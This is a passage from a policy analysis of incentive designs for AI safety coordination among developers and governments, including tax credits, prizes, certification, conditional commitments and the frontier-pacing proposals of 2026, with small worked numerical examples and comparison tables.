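A second credit would go to customers, so a business that chose a certified AI service might get back 10% of what it spent. This would also influence foreign developers who wanted American customers. Arbel cites as a precedent the tax advantage for energy-efficient appliances and vehicles, which led Korean, Japanese and Chinese manufacturers to redesign their products.

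Tax credits cost much more than targeted payments. In the group of ten developers that stalled after four had adopted, paying one developer 1.6 and another 0.5 was enough to bring in all six that remained. But a tax law can't easily single out two companies. A credit of 1.6 for every developer would cost 16 instead of 2.1, and 40% of the money would go to the four that had adopted without it. The government could at least end the credit once all ten had adopted.

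The most serious difficulty is telling safety research from ordinary product development, because better training may make a model both more obedient and more useful. Arbel proposes audits and argues that companies already spend as much as they want on capabilities, so they would have little reason to divert a modest subsidy. But a company can collect the credit without diverting anything, by relabeling work it had already planned.

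Purchasing preferences offer a smaller *b* to each developer that follows. Suppose a government reserves contracts worth 10 a year for certified developers and divides them equally. The first developer to qualify initially gets 10, but the tenth gets only 1. Purchasing preferences are therefore better at starting a chain of commitments than at finishing one.

Prizes cost less. The Baldrige Award, which the US government gives for quality in business, carries no cash, and an analysis commissioned by the agency that runs it estimated its benefits at about 820 times its costs. Workplaces in a voluntary federal safety programme have injury rates about 50% below their industries' averages. Neither figure is strong evidence, because the agency had an interest in a good result and workplaces that are already safe are more likely to apply to a safety programme.

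Arbel's proposed safety medal would usefully require winners to publish some of their practices or tools. In Bosetti and colleagues' experiment, groups had fewer leaders when the gains from leadership were shared. A medal would give early movers something in return for sharing. Arbel also suggests letting inventors of safety methods charge modest royalties on fair terms, although each royalty would reduce what the next developer saves.

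### Certification tied to market access

Robert Trager and others proposed in 2023 that an International AI Organisation should certify countries, not individual companies. According to Scholefield and colleagues, a certified country would have to meet international standards and restrict trade in AI products with uncertified countries. Governments would also license developers to train large models, so that cloud companies could refuse computing power to anyone without a licence.

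Under this design, the benefit of joining grows as more countries join. Suppose ten countries trade AI products with one another. Each trading relationship is worth 1 to each side, and meeting the standard costs each country 2.

| Other countries already certified | Loss from staying out | Loss from joining |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 9 + 2 = 11 |
| 5 | 5 | 4 + 2 = 6 |
| 6 | 6 | 3 + 2 = 5 |
| 9 | 9 | 0 + 2 = 2 |

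Once six countries have certified, the rest want to join. But the first country to certify would cut itself off from all nine of its partners. Certification can therefore sustain a large group but can't start one unless the founders join at the same time or have very large markets. Scholefield and colleagues think an agreement that includes the United States and China could give other countries a powerful incentive to sign.

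Research by Hoffman and others found that international treaties have worked better when they concerned trade or finance and included enforcement. This is encouraging, though governments may accept enforcement mainly where they already expect to comply. The EU's AI Act similarly uses market access, by keeping non-compliant systems out of the EU.

Certification is hard to apply to the countries that matter most. The United States was powerful enough to win an exemption from the global minimum tax, which also penalised holdouts through other countries' laws. A trade restriction wouldn't hurt a government that builds a dangerous model for its own military, because it wouldn't be selling the model abroad. Tests also can't yet prove that a model is safe, so a certificate could confirm only that a country licenses its developers and inspects them properly.

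A poorer country might also lose access to foreign AI because it can't afford a testing institute to carry out inspections, even if it has no dangerous developers. Regional institutes, which Scholefield and colleagues mention as a way to support such countries, would make certification fairer and cheaper to join.

### Commitments that take effect together

A conditional commitment takes effect only if enough others make the same promise, so each actor can decide as though the others had already joined. It does not make any safety measure cheaper in advance.

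In the stalled group, each of the six reluctant developers had a net cost of 6 before savings from other adopters, and the four existing adopters saved it only 4.4. If all six join together, each has nine fellow adopters, who save it 9.9 and bring its net cost to 6 − 9.9 = −3.9. All six would therefore sign a joint promise without being paid.

If each adoption also makes staying out more profitable by 0.3, the joint promise still works, but without it only the first developer would adopt.

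| | No gain from staying out | Gain of 0.3 per adopter |
|---|---|---|
| Net help from each other adopter | 1.1 | 0.8 |
| Net cost if all nine others join | 6 − 9.9 = −3.9 | 6 − 7.2 = −1.2 |
| Other adopters needed to make joining worthwhile | 6 | 8 |
| Lowest workable minimum number of members | 7 | 9 |

The minimum number of signatories should be as low as the arithmetic allows. If all ten developers must sign, any one developer can demand a payment for its signature. With the minimum of nine in the right-hand column, one developer can refuse without blocking the agreement, and it would then gain 1.2 by joining.

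Each developer must also believe that the others are complying. In the right-hand column, if two of the nine others secretly skip the measure, an honest member's net cost is 6 − 5.6 = 0.4, and it would do better to drop the measure too. In the left-hand column, the agreement could hold with three members cheating. As long as developers must adopt the whole measure or none of it, nobody in either column gains by cheating while everyone else complies, so the purpose of verification is to reassure members that the others are complying.

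This changes if the gain from staying out is larger. At 0.5 per adopter, complying leaves a member 6 − 5.4 = 0.6 worse off even when all the others comply, so the agreement needs penalties. If inspectors catch half of all cheats and wrongly punish 5% of honest members, the penalty has to exceed about 1.3. If they catch only 10% of cheats, the penalty has to exceed 12, and an honest member would lose an average of 0.6 to mistaken punishments, which might keep it from signing. Better inspection therefore helps deter cheats and attract members.

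Scholefield and colleagues describe four ways to verify an AI agreement. The most feasible is to follow chips through customs and financial records, and the next is to use satellites and infrared cameras to look for data centres. Inspections are harder to arrange, although the Chemical Weapons Convention lets inspectors visit a country that others suspect of cheating. Devices built into chips are the least feasible for now. The easiest methods reveal the least. Customs records may show that a company bought 100,000 chips, but not whether it used them to train a forbidden model.

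Scholefield and colleagues also propose a conditional AI safety treaty, in which the condition is how dangerous a model is. Developers would need audits for any model trained with more than a set amount of computing power. If government safety institutes found the risk unacceptable, member countries would have to make sure that development paused. The provisions set no minimum number of members, but Scholefield and colleagues say the treaty would need the United States and China to be effective.

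A government can more easily promise to pause if danger is found than promise to pause regardless. If a pause would mean a loss of 20 units and the government sees a 10% chance of having to order one, its expected loss is 2 units. A government that considers the danger exaggerated might sign more readily, because it expects the institutes to find nothing. But it would have to trust the institutes, and neither the United States nor China is likely to let foreign officials stop its leading developers based on tests that are still unreliable.

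One treaty could combine the two kinds of condition. It could take effect once both the United States and China had ratified it, and require a pause only when the institutes found a serious danger. Governments would first have to agree which models to cover. Scholefield and colleagues review proposals with thresholds from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations, a ten-thousandfold range. They suspect that governments will act only after concrete harm, so they recommend that companies report incidents now.

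### The pacing proposals of 2026

In the second half of 2026, several proposals for slowing AI development came from inside the companies building it. The first was a letter from employees, including senior executives, asking the American government to help build the tools for a slowdown in case one became necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Their stated reason was that every company and country is "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" (quoted in Mowshowitz, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*).

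The signatories wanted the means to coordinate and verify a slowdown, but did not yet ask anyone to slow down. Without those means, a conditional promise is worth little. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) presents the companies' position as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each would race whatever the others did. If they are instead in a trust dilemma, in which each would slow down if it were confident the others would too, good verification might be nearly enough by itself to bring about a slowdown.

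In September, Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies should improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up. Under the three-step plan, companies would give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, democratic governments and industry would manage the pace together, and the United States would seek safety cooperation with China while keeping its export controls. Anthropic committed to the first step alone and has since begun working with such evaluators. The other two steps, which would do more to slow development, depend on governments and other companies.

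According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, the heads of rivals OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and SpaceX expressed support within hours, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang disagreed. Such quick support is easy to give, however, and none of it included a promise with a date. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that commercial racing is dangerous but objects to letting the industry regulate itself, and notes that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to go public. Competitors might also worry that a common speed limit would preserve Anthropic's lead.

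Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, turned the plan into an outline for legislation in November. It would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, and Parekh summarises its five parts:

- Companies would assess a frontier model's risks when they begin to train it or use it internally, as well as at release.
- The government or licensed testers would examine models and could block both their release and their training.
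- Outside evaluators would work inside the companies, as bank supervisors do.
- Companies would wait before using a much more capable model to help build the next one.
- Companies could not train or deploy models beyond certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security.

A law of this kind has the same effect within one country as a conditional commitment, because it binds every competitor there at the same time, but it does not bind competitors abroad.

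Anthropic also took some steps without waiting for a law. Besides pausing general releases, it postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. It will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model for research that would make later models more capable, while Amodei proposes a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days. This suggests, roughly, that Anthropic will accept less than a quarter as much restraint alone as it would if its competitors had to do the same.

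Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers Anthropic's 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate. It may still be a useful start. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the wait could grow over time, and other companies can watch how it works. But Amodei calls these steps experiments, not permanent commitments, so rivals can't count on them.

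Amodei expects competitors to follow partly because of recruitment. When a candidate chooses Anthropic because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. After a few of these conversations, Amodei says, those companies nearly always become much more interested in the practice. This would be a catalytic effect through *b*, since the early mover puts companies without the practice at a greater disadvantage. The evidence is one executive's recollection, and the effect probably fades once every company has the practice and candidates choose on other grounds. Amodei also acknowledges that although leading companies have the most influence of this kind, staying in the lead speeds up the whole field.

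OpenAI made its own proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, on the same day as Amodei's second essay. The proposal, by Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and the company, argues for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that AI companies would agree on the limits and put safeguards in place before each step up. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, quotes Altman as saying the limits could rise as confidence in safety measures and human capabilities grow. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, calls this a fancy way of saying there are no limits.

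OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested a measure called perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. A model that typically gives the correct next token a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10, and a better model has a lower one. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's Jared Kaplan (2026) explains that each company would adopt "common limits" based on this and other measurements, and promise not to cross one until it could understand and monitor its models well enough.

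The promise depends on progress in safety, but not on what other companies do. A developer that adopted the limits alone would have to stop at the first one while its rivals continued, so it would have the full incentive to stay out. The limits could instead take effect only once a minimum number of companies had joined. This would solve the problem if the companies could verify each other's measurements.

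The yardstick has already helped participation spread a little. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Pachocki acknowledging that OpenAI's figures would show competitors where the company stood, but he published them anyway. Kaplan then published Anthropic's figures and described this as "responding in kind". Companies rarely say so plainly that they are following a rival's example, though publishing a chart is much easier than stopping at a limit.

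Kaplan calls perplexity an excellent research tool but sees drawbacks in basing a limit on it. Perplexity does not depend on reinforcement learning, a later stage of training. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports two of Anthropic's concerns. A perplexity limit would give companies a reason to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has its own safety problems, and they could use the time before the next limit to find better ways to train. Lorica shows how much reinforcement learning can add by comparing OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which predicted text about equally well but had capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of that gain came from reinforcement learning.

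Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimates how much progress would continue under a limit on perplexity. Among open models with the same perplexity, capability scores rose about 52% as fast as scores at the frontier of open models (plausibly between 35% and 75%). A limit on perplexity alone might therefore halve the speed of progress at best. The estimate may not apply to the leading companies' closed models, especially if a limit led them to put more effort into later stages of training. It is still a good reason to combine a perplexity limit with direct tests of dangerous capabilities.

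### When easy entry keeps ambition low

Starting with terms everyone will accept and adding the hard parts later can backfire, even though flexible pledges attract more members than binding ones. Suppose the measure facing the six reluctant developers has an easy part, such as publishing a framework, and a hard part, such as delaying dangerous models. For each developer, every other adopter reduces the burden of each part by 0.55, and the gain from staying out comes entirely from the hard part.

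| If all nine others adopt | Easy part | Hard part | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original net cost | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Saving from the others | 4.95 | 4.95 | 9.9 |
| Competitive gain given up | 0 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| Final net cost | −2.95 | 1.75 | −1.2 |

If the developers can choose only between both parts and neither, they all sign. If they adopt the easy part first, they later refuse the hard part, because they already have the benefits that would have induced them to accept restraint.

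Each member would do best to keep the easy part of the package and quietly drop the hard part. Members could prevent this by sharing their tools only with those that do both parts. For catastrophic risks, though, withholding safety tools could be dangerous, because members would want even a careless developer to have good ones.

The White House accord of 2026 looks more like easy entry, since its terms mainly concern oversight. If its standards become binding in stages, it may grow stronger, as some trade agreements did. But if the companies come to see an audit as their whole obligation, asking them for a delay may be harder.

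A pledge could also include a stronger commitment that takes effect once others join. For example, Anthropic could keep its 14-day wait and promise to extend it to 60 days once its three closest competitors adopted the same rule. Anthropic would still act first, its rivals would know what they could gain by following, and nobody would have to negotiate the longer wait from scratch.

### Which designs suit which harms

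The best design depends on what stops people from acting. For individual harms, the obstacle is often a lack of expertise or enforcement. For collective harms, it is more often the fear of acting alone, and for distributional harms, it is usually opposition from those who would have to pay.

| Design | Individual harm | Collective harm | Distributional harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flexible pledges | Useful, because those who act keep most of the benefit | Good for starting, but weak on restraint because careless developers can promise little | Weak, because those who profit from the shift will offer little |
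| Shared tests and assistance | Strong, because others can reuse legal texts and audit methods | Strong for spreading knowledge, even to rivals, but no help with the cost of delay | Helps governments run programmes, but doesn't settle who pays |
| Reporting and peer review | Useful if victims, customers or regulators can act on the reports | Helps members check each other, but misses those that don't report | Can show who gains and who loses, but doesn't compensate anyone |
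| Tax credits and purchasing | Useful where buyers can choose a safer product | Can pay reluctant developers to join, if auditors can recognise real safety work | Poor for tax credits, which move public money to developers |
| Certification and market access | Strong for large markets dealing with foreign suppliers | Strong once most large markets join, but misses military systems | Can stop countries from undercutting each other's taxes, but may exclude poorer ones |
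| Conditional commitments | Seldom needed, because acting alone already pays | The best fit, because they remove the penalty for acting alone if members can verify compliance | Useful for taxes and levies that would otherwise drive companies abroad |
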